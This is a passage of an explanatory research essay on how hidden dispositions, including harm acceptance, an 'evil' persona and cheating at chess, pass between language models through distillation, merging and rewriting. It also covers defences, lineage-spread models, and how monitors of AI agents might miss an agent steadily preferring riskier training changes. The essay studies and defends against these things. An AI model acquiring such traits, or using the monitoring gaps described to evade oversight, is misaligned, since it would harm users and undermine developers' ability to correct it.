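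The student may also learn the teacher's topic rather than its attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed some teachers to hate cats. Their students named cats as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The attitude did matter for other traits. Students of a teacher that loved the color crimson named it as their favorite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it.

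Nief and colleagues found that the learned change depends on context. They trained their students with an opening instruction that named the model as Qwen. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the preference, and switching it off only there removed most of the preference. This helps explain why their students' preferences often vanished under a different instruction. The important changes were in the first half of the layers, which fits Schrodi and colleagues' finding that training a single early layer is enough for transfer.

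### Adapter size, optimizer and amount of data

An adapter's rank is the number of directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. If so, a developer could prevent it by not using adapters.

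Feng and colleagues traced the peak to a shared learning rate. Small adapters need a higher rate than large ones, so the smallest had hardly changed in the original comparison. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. They picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical run. But with more lists, training all the weights no longer protected the student, and Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent.

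Plain gradient descent matters here because Blank and colleagues had argued that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. They found that a few adapter weights have very large gradients, which overwhelm the weak but consistent push toward the teacher's vector. For example, if one weight's gradient swings between +100 and −100 while another's stays at 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001 moves the first weight by 0.01 per step and the second by 0.0001. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the steady weight can move as fast as the erratic one.

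Tang and colleagues found that a much higher learning rate can compensate. More varied data also helps. In Feng and colleagues' tests, gradient descent transferred a preference for cats from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, with the same number of training steps. Adam transferred the preference even from the repeated lists. The optimizer therefore affects how easily a preference transfers, but transfer doesn't require a particular one.

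Feng and colleagues offer one explanation for the effects of both rank and data. A small adapter restricts how a model can change, which is a form of regularization, meaning anything that favors simpler solutions over memorizing examples. They suggest that "love cats" is a simple change that explains many lists slightly better, while memorization becomes harder with every new list. Other kinds of regularization had the predicted effect. With 10,000 lists, rank-256 adapters barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty on the size of their weights they acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 adapters did, or more strongly. A developer might use such a penalty as a precaution, because it keeps the student close to the original model, but in these experiments it made the student acquire the preference more strongly.

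The explanation may hold only for simple traits. A complicated disposition might need a larger adapter, but Feng and colleagues have only preliminary results on this. They also did not train their students on a useful skill, so it is unclear whether training all the weights on a small dataset would block a disposition while preserving most of the skill.

More data also makes the transferred trait more specific. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on different numbers of off-topic examples and subtracted the scores of matched controls from theirs. With little data, a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. The teacher's animal gained more than every alternative for 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, and for 14 with 40,000. The improvement came from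 variety, since the scores also rose when the researchers increased only the number of different examples and kept the total at 60,000 training rows.

The same happened with a more worrying trait. Dong and colleagues instructed a teacher to be evil and tested its students on 300 prompts.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, judged by models | Unsafe answers, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Control teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
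| Evil teacher, 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Evil teacher, 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| Evil teacher, 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

A small trial run can underestimate how much of a disposition the full dataset will transfer. Distillation on probabilities needs much less variety in its texts. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

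Schrodi and colleagues found that simple paraphrases of the prompts mostly suppressed transfer through numbers, even when the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases. By contrast, when Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, transfer increased by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. Noise helped remove a suppressed ability in the unlearning experiments, but it is evidently not a general protection.

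### Filtering and rewriting the answers

Filtering by content is the easiest remedy and usually the first one tried. It works on whatever a person or a judge model can recognize in a single example, and stricter judges reduced the transfer of a religious preference through prose. But a filter that checks one list of numbers at a time cannot find a change in number frequencies across the whole dataset, because every list can look normal while the collection still favors certain numbers.

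Auditors may eventually be able to examine the dataset as a whole. Hadley and Gultepe report that gradients from a steered teacher's data correlate with the steering vector used to produce it, so an auditor might be able to check data for a known vector. Amjith and colleagues mention work by Hu and colleagues, who recover a hidden trait from the data by searching for a prompt that explains it.

The filter itself can also introduce a disposition if a biased model does the filtering. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues tested, a model writes nothing and only chooses among existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The score of a pair is

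w = log(preferred ÷ rejected, with the biasing instruction) − log(preferred ÷ rejected, without it),

where "preferred" and "rejected" stand for the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. If an instruction to love owls raises the ratio from 2 to 6, the pair scores log 6 − log 2 = 1.1. Students trained to favor the preferred answers in high-scoring pairs can acquire the liking for owls, although the selecting model wrote none of the answers.

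Rewriting takes more compute, because another model has to regenerate the whole dataset, and it makes some answers wrong. Tang and Yen had each of their three untrained student models paraphrase the correct answers of the harm-accepting, original and harm-avoiding teachers. The gap in harm avoidance between students of the two opposite teachers remained statistically significant for every combination of rewriter and student.

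The size of the gap depended on both the student and the model that rewrote the answers. For the Granite student, the gap was 23.5 points without rewriting, 22.2 after rewriting by Qwen, 14.7 after Ministral and 7.3 after Granite. But Granite's rewriting only reduced the Qwen student's gap from 27.7 to 26.5 points. These comparisons are slightly rough because the researchers kept only questions whose rewritten answers were all still correct. Most of the improvement on MMLU-Pro also remained after rewriting, except in Granite students that learned from Ministral's rewritten answers.

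Rewriting may fail because a paraphrase keeps many of the original choices. After Qwen rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of the words taken from divergence tokens were still divergence tokens. The rewriter also influences the student, in effect becoming a second donor, so the developer has to examine its dispositions too. A Qwen student trained on the original teacher's answers ended up 14.5 points less harm-avoidant than before training when Ministral had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more harm-avoidant when Granite had.

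### Leaving out divergence tokens and mixing teachers

If a small share of tokens carries much of the disposition, a developer can keep the answers and ignore those tokens during training. Tang and Yen tested this on the two students with the largest gaps. They gave each answer to both Qwen3-32B teachers and marked every token that the teacher that wrote the answer would choose but the opposite teacher would not. These tokens made up about 2% of the answers.

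The marked words looked ordinary. They included "spread", "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. The researchers excluded only the marked occurrences from the loss, because deleting a word everywhere would be too crude. "How" was a divergence token in only 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the other teacher's. As a control, they excluded the same number of other positions, chosen at random.

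| Student | Positions excluded | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 31.0% | 58.1% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 27.5% | 53.6% | 26.1 |
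| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |

Excluding the divergence tokens reduced the gap by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Compared with excluding random tokens, the reductions were 28% and 64%. The remaining gap was statistically significant in both students, whereas the same method largely suppressed transfer through number lists. Differences in accuracy on unseen MMLU-Pro questions were not statistically significant.

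The gap is a good measure of the teacher's overall influence, but a developer with a harm-accepting donor cares mainly about that donor's student. In Qwen, the remedy reduced the gap almost entirely by making the other student less harm-avoidant. The harm-accepting teacher's student recovered only 0.7 of the 14.6 points separating it from the original teacher's student. In Granite, the corresponding student recovered 8.8 of 16.6 points.

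The method's main drawback is that it needs a second teacher. Someone has to build a version of the donor with a contrasting disposition and compare the two models' predictions at every position. This requires having the donor's weights and knowing which disposition to contrast, so the method is of little use when the donor is a commercial model or has a goal nobody suspects.

Mixing data from different teachers requires no such knowledge. Schrodi and colleagues trained students on a mixture of number lists from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference, and the preference mostly failed to transfer. In merging, by contrast, a disposition shared by both models persisted. Mixing probably blocked transfer because the two teachers express the preference through different numbers, so neither pattern is consistent across the data. It may work less well with prose, because teachers with the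 same disposition could choose similar words and arguments.

If the teachers have different dispositions, the student may acquire several of them. Dong and colleagues found that multiple traits compete instead of simply adding up, and that initially weak traits became more visible with more data. A developer who mixes teachers to dilute a disposition could partly undo the dilution by enlarging the dataset.

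The safest version replaces a suspect teacher's answers with those of a teacher known to be clean. When Tang and Yen replaced answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the original one, harm avoidance increased and accuracy on unseen questions did not change significantly. The drawback is that the suspect teacher may be the only one good enough to provide the wanted capability, which is often why the developer chose it.

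### Alignment training after the transfer

A developer who cannot clean the data can still train the student again. Tang and Yen tried three kinds of additional training on students of the original and harm-accepting teachers. Safety fine-tuning trained the student on example answers from a public safety dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Generic DPO used the same safety prompts as the fine-tuning, and targeted DPO used scenarios like those in the harm-avoidance test. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

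| Student and its teacher | No further training | Safety fine-tuning | Generic DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original teacher | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite, original teacher | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

After safety fine-tuning, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 60.0% of harmful requests, up from 20.5%, and its accuracy on unseen MMLU-Pro questions fell from 57.9% to 42.9%. Training on a dataset described as safety data evidently doesn't guarantee a safer model.

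Both kinds of DPO raised harm avoidance in every student and left accuracy about the same, but neither erased the teacher's influence. With generic DPO, the gap between the two Qwen students narrowed only from 14.6 to 12.8 points, and the gap between the two Granite students narrowed from 16.6 to 7.0.

How serious this is depends on the developer's aim. After generic DPO, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 65.5% of scenarios, far more often than the student of the original teacher had before any DPO. Generic DPO can therefore bring a student to a required level of caution, but a developer cannot rely on it to remove every trace of the donor's disposition. It also reduced how often the same student chose the practical option when only property was at risk, from 92.7% to 75.4%. Targeted DPO kept that rate at 84.8% but raised harm avoidance less.

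Distilling the original aligned model back into the student worked better in Askin and colleagues' experiments, removing nearly all of the misalignment, but it requires a clean model to distill from. Subtracting a task vector is another option, but it has worked poorly against emergent misalignment.

### Examining the recipient

None of these remedies is reliable enough to make testing unnecessary. The most informative behavioral tests use ambiguous cases, in which a reasonable model could go either way and a disposition can decide its choice. Requests for plainly harmful help are less informative. After generic DPO, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 4.0% of such requests, compared with 7.0% for the student of the original teacher. It looked slightly safer on this refusal test, but it still accepted a risk to people more often than the other student when avoiding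 that risk would interfere with its task.

Direct questions can miss a disposition too. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, but brought up their teacher's animal when asked for a story or everyday advice. They recommend testing with both kinds of prompt. The developer should also test under several opening instructions, including the one used in training, because some preferences appear under only one of them.

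To attribute a result to the donor, the developer also needs a control student, which roughly doubles the cost of training. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that both students should train on as much data as the final model. Training them on less would save money, but they might then show no trait, or a related trait instead of the donor's.

Behavior is not the only evidence. A developer who has the student's weights before and after training can also inspect the difference. Amjith and colleagues do this with what they call a weight lens. For each candidate word, they take the direction that represents it in the original model's activations, and measure how much of the student's weight update points that way:

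score(word) = sum over the updated matrices of ‖(word's direction)ᵀ × update‖²

As a toy example, suppose the update is a single matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1), then "cat" scores 3² = 9 and "dog" scores 1² = 1, so the lens picks "cat". The calculation doesn't require the training data or any answers from the student.

Amjith and colleagues tried the lens on 30 students that had learned a preference for an animal or a color from number lists. The lens ranked 12,688 English words, and the correct one came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, the top word was a near miss, such as "kitten" for cats. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by the probability each student assigned to them, the right answer came first for at most 17 students, compared with 25 when the lens ranked them.

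The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no hidden preference, so the researchers compared each student's score with the scores of 10 neutral students. Over the English words, this comparison perfectly separated students with a trait from neutral ones. The method is promising, but every teacher in these tests got its trait from an instruction, most of the tests used one base model, and each trait had a name. A readiness to accept harm or cheat may not correspond to any single word, and the developer would have to think of the right phrase before the lens could rank it.

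Records of where the data came from help with dispositions that all these tests miss. They should cover every model that wrote, paraphrased, scored or selected examples, because each role can influence the student. They should also list each model's base and, if possible, its own training data, since Tang and colleagues found that equally biased teachers can pass on very different amounts of bias depending on how they acquired it. If a donor later turns out to have an unwanted disposition, the developer can identify the students that learned from it and retrain them without its contribution.

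## What repeated transfers do to competing lineages

A developer can judge a single transfer by how much of the donor's disposition arrives with the capability. When many developers take capabilities from one another, what would have happened without the transfers matters too, because a lineage with changed goals can also spread those goals by winning users from rivals that don't copy its capability.

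### One capability and two lineages

The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the two effects compare. Lineage A has changed goals and 10% of all AI use. Its rivals have the other 90% and none of the changed goals. A finds a capability that makes its use grow 5% a month faster than theirs, with continuous compounding. If x is A's share, then after t months

x / (1 − x) = (0.1 / 0.9) × e^(0.05t).

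Once the rivals acquire the capability, both sides grow at the same rate and A's share stops changing. If the rivals take 4 months to acquire it, the ratio of A's use to theirs rises from 0.11 to 0.14, and A ends with 12% of use. If they take 48 months, the ratio rises to 1.22 and A ends with 55%. Copying the capability after 4 months instead of 48, without copying the changed goals, would therefore limit those goals to about a fifth of the use they would otherwise reach.

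Now suppose each rival also absorbs a fraction g of A's disposition when it copies the capability after 4 months. If A's disposition counts as 1 and the rivals' original disposition as 0, the average across all use is

0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × g = 0.12 + 0.88g.

Without exchange, the average after 48 months is 0.55. With exchange, it is 0.12 + 0.88g, so exchange spreads the changed goals more than isolation does when g exceeds about 0.49. Measured co-transfer between models with different bases ranges from almost nothing to about 65%, which includes values on both sides of this threshold.

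The break-even value depends heavily on how long the rivals would have needed on their own. In general,

break-even g = (A's share without exchange − A's share with exchange) / (1 − A's share with exchange).

The table gives this value for three growth advantages. The rivals always copy after 4 months.

| Time rivals would need on their own | 2% monthly advantage | 5% monthly advantage | 10% monthly advantage |
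|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 24 months | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 48 months | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

Exchange protects best against a lineage whose large advantage no rival could match for years. If rivals would have caught up within a year without exchange, even slight co-transfer cancels the benefit.

Comparing the two cases only at month 48 also favors exchange, because exchange spreads the goals much earlier. With g = 0.3, the average jumps to 0.38 at month 4, a level A would need about 34 months to reach without exchange. Using the average over all 48 months instead of the final value lowers the break-even g from 0.49 to 0.21.

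The average also doesn't show how the disposition is distributed. At the break-even value, exchange leaves every rival with about half of A's disposition, while under isolation 45% of use goes to models that have none of it. Exchange may be preferable if the disposition is dangerous only at full strength. However, some of the most effective remedies need a model free of the disposition, and exchange could leave developers without one.

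### How quickly rivals catch up

In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that since January the most capable open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap on its index of overall capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of the lag was three months.

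The lag varies by subject and by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the lag is almost twice as long as public benchmarks show.

None of these figures measures copying. Developers of open models may catch up through their own research, by using published methods, or by distilling closed models, and the lag doesn't show how much each contributes. The lag is also measured between the best open model and the best closed one, so a typical rival probably takes longer to catch up.

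Suppose copying takes four months, but the rivals could have matched the capability on their own in eight. A would then reach 14% of use without exchange instead of 12%, and the break-even g would be only 0.03. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that exchange protects against changed goals. If the rivals can catch up quickly on their own, copying saves them little time and still exposes them to the donor's disposition.

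### Repeated rounds

A small amount of co-transfer can add up. Suppose the rivals keep copying from A, and each time they absorb a fraction g of the remaining difference between their disposition and A's. If nothing else changes the disposition, then after n rounds they have

1 − (1 − g)^n

of it. With g = 0.1, this is 10% after one round, 41% after five and 72% after twelve. A developer who finds 10% acceptable in each transfer, and always compares the new model with the previous one, could miss the accumulation.

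The remaining difference, (1 − g)^n, shrinks geometrically, as does the association between two genes under recombination. But these transfers erase the differences between lineages, as in blending inheritance, whereas recombination breaks up combinations of genes within a lineage.

Corrective training can limit the accumulation. If the developer removes a fraction c of the disposition after every round, it levels off at

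(1 − c)g / [1 − (1 − c)(1 − g)].

With g = 0.1 and c = 0.2, that is about 29%.

A may also keep finding new capabilities. Suppose it finds one every four months for 48 months, each worth another 5% in monthly growth, and the rivals copy each one just as A finds the next. The rivals are then always one capability behind, so A keeps its 5% advantage and reaches 55% of use. With g = 0.1 and no corrective training, the rivals have 72% of its disposition by then, and the average is 0.87. Without exchange, A's advantages would have accumulated and given it nearly all use. Exchange still helps here, but much less than in the single-capability example.

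### When donors already share the disposition

If every developer chose a donor at random, exchange wouldn't change the average disposition, because some recipients would move toward donors with more of it and others toward donors with less. The changed goals spread in the examples above because every rival copies the leader. In general,

change in average = g × (recipients' share of use) × (donors' average disposition − recipients' average disposition).

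When the donors and recipients already share a disposition, the last term is zero, so exchange neither spreads nor dilutes it. A developer looking for a donor without the disposition may not find one. Similarly, merging two misaligned models left most of their shared misalignment in place.

Repeated merging tends to lead to stagnation, because the models being merged grow more alike. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in the ancestry of one of the highest-ranked merged models on a public leaderboard, and compared the stagnation to inbreeding.

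This work did not examine whether unwanted dispositions converged too. But if the top models on a leaderboard are close relatives, a developer who takes a capability from several of them has fewer independent donors than it seems.

If several rivals distill the same closed model, their students may acquire the same disposition from it even if they have different base models. Mixing the students' outputs later would probably not remove that disposition.

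### Merging and distillation in practice

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzes the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. It describes merges as "considerably more rare" than other ways of deriving one model from another, but gives no count. The study includes only relationships that developers recorded, so it misses unreported merges.

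Most recorded lineages are short. Fine-tuning produced 191,072 parent–child links, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. A few lineages reach nearly 40 generations. Downloads show a similar pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads and models with continued pretraining for 16%, while models that went through two or more rounds of changes account for 7%.

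Merged models have been prominent out of proportion to their numbers. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, mention their widespread presence on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Merging can matter even when it is rare if other developers copy the most successful merged models, much as rare gene transfer matters in the model of bacterial mutators.

Laufer and colleagues expect that if merges become common, nearly all models on the platform could join a single connected family. But a recorded connection doesn't mean that traits can pass easily between the models it links. Ordinary merging works only between models with the same base, so many new links would probably join branches that were already related.

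In the same records, documentation gets thinner as lineages grow. A parent's model card (the page that describes a model) is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards that mention automatic generation. A developer several generations down may therefore struggle to find out which donors contributed to a model.

Distillation is common, but it is even harder for outsiders to measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. This is more like reproduction within a lineage than recombination between lineages. If the smaller model shares the larger one's base, its developer should expect it to inherit many of the larger model's dispositions too.

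Anthropic also accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government accused Chinese AI companies in September 2026 of copying models on an industrial scale.

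Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a count of exchanges doesn't show what their models learned. The count is about a thousand times the 16,364 questions Tang and Yen started with in their experiment, where a disposition passed between models with different bases. The exchanges were spread over three companies and may have differed greatly from those questions, so the comparison shows only that a lack of data probably wouldn't prevent co-transfer.

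The donor in these reports is Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, presents itself as careful. If Claude's dispositions passed to the recipients, those dispositions may have included some that Anthropic wanted, such as caution about harm. Co-transfer spreads the dispositions of the most copied lineage, so it is harmful only if those dispositions are harmful.

### Differences from sexual reproduction

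Standard models of recombination assume random mating, but developers choose donors for their capabilities. If a looser training method produces the most capable models, developers will copy those models more often, along with any changed goals that transfer with the capabilities.

An automated search can make this preference explicit. M2N2, the evolutionary merging method by Abrantes and colleagues, chooses a partner B for model A by calculating

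attraction = Σ (credit available for the example / total score of all models on it) × max(B's score − A's score, 0),

where the sum runs over all test examples. Suppose A fails two examples. Ten models can solve the first, including B, but only model C can solve the second. If each example has a credit of 1, B's attraction is 1/10 and C's is 1. The search therefore prefers C, which has the rare skill. If looser methods produce more rare skills, this rule will tend to favor models from looser lineages.

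Transfers between AI models also usually go one way. Recombination by itself reshuffles alleles without making any of them more common, but distillation copies a disposition into the recipient while the donor keeps it, so more models end up with it. Transfers can therefore spread the changed goals further than they would spread if the lineages stayed isolated, even if the goals provide no advantage.

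Unlike organisms, developers can test an offspring before letting it reproduce. M2N2 adds a merged model to its collection only if it beats the worst model already there. Developers can similarly reject a recipient that has acquired too much of the donor's disposition.

Raynes and colleagues suggest that mutators may greatly reduce fitness right away in plants with a long haploid stage, such as mosses and ferns, because that stage exposes harmful mutations. Testing can likewise expose a model's disposition that would stay hidden in ordinary use, but only if the developer tests for the right thing.

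In the two-lineage example, the rivals can take time for such tests with little effect on A's final share. Delaying the transfer from month 4 to month 8 raises that share from 12% to 14%. If the extra four months reduce g from 0.3 to 0.1, the average disposition falls from 0.38 to 0.23. It would still fall slightly if the delay reduced g only to 0.28. This calculation covers only the spread of the changed goals, and a company that loses customers during the delay may weigh the delay differently.

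Another difference is that closed weights limit most competitors, including developers of open models, to distilling from text outputs. Companies that keep their weights closed can still merge or fine-tune open models.

A donor can also try to block distillation. This would keep its rivals from acquiring its dispositions, but it would prolong its advantage. If the donor is the lineage with changed goals, successful blocking moves the outcome from the average of 0.12 + 0.88g toward the 55% that A reaches alone. So whether society should want a closed lineage to prevent copying depends on how well outsiders can verify its goals.

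### Where the AI mutator sits

The AI equivalent of a mutator allele may be a developer's loose training practice. Because that practice lies in people's decisions and not in the weights, a rival that merges or distills the resulting model can get the capability, and perhaps the changed goals, while still training its own models carefully. A single transfer would then completely separate the mutator from the useful change.

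The practice can still spread by imitation. Other developers might conclude that looser checks explain a competitor's success, or relax their own to keep up. They are under less pressure to do so if they can copy the capability, because they don't need looser checks to get it.

Skipping checks also saves resources, as less accurate copying can in an organism. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) computing power to safety work, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven R&D. These percentages roughly indicate how much computing power a developer could save by dropping safety work, although Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

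If models direct the training of their successors, the mutator becomes part of the weights. A model might then be disposed to accept changes whose effects on its successor's goals it can't verify, and that disposition can transfer to a recipient along with a capability.

According to Raj, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from an index that uses Epoch AI's six-level scale. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic did not find it fully autonomous in any area measured.

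Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the prototype index by examining its own work records, including Slack messages. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have, which might eventually make such figures easier to check.

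Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures who carries out the work, not who decides what the next model should value. Claude could complete most of a project's tasks while people choose the training goals and reject unsafe results, or it could lead only a few tasks that include those decisions. The figure therefore suggests that the mutator could soon be partly in the weights, but not that it already is.

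Human supervision may not catch a small change in how a model makes these decisions. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached people. Such monitoring may stop a plainly dangerous action but miss an agent that repeatedly prefers slightly riskier training changes, because no single action may look worth blocking.

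Suppose a careful model allows an unwanted change of goals in 1% of the successors it trains, and a loose model in 10%. If a transfer moves the careful model 30% of the way toward the loose model's rate, its own rate rises to 3.7%. If its successors inherit that rate, the chance of at least one unwanted change over ten generations rises from about 10% to 31%. The developer could test the first recipient for the donor's current goals, find none, and still have a lineage that is more likely to change its goals later. These rates are again assumptions, but they illustrate why a transferred mutator could do more lasting damage than a transferred goal.

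Anthropic has warned, according to Tom's Hardware, that the occasional misalignment of current models could become more common and harder to understand as those models build the next generation. If other developers also distill those models, problems in how the models train successors could spread to lineages that never used them for R&D.

Researchers have transferred a readiness to cheat at chess and a willingness to accept harm between models, but apparently not a model's standards for training its successor. To test whether those standards transfer, they could give donors and recipients the same proposed training changes, including some that improve performance but have unknown effects on goals, and compare how often each model accepts the risky ones. The experiment would also need a control recipient trained on the output of a careful donor with the same capability.
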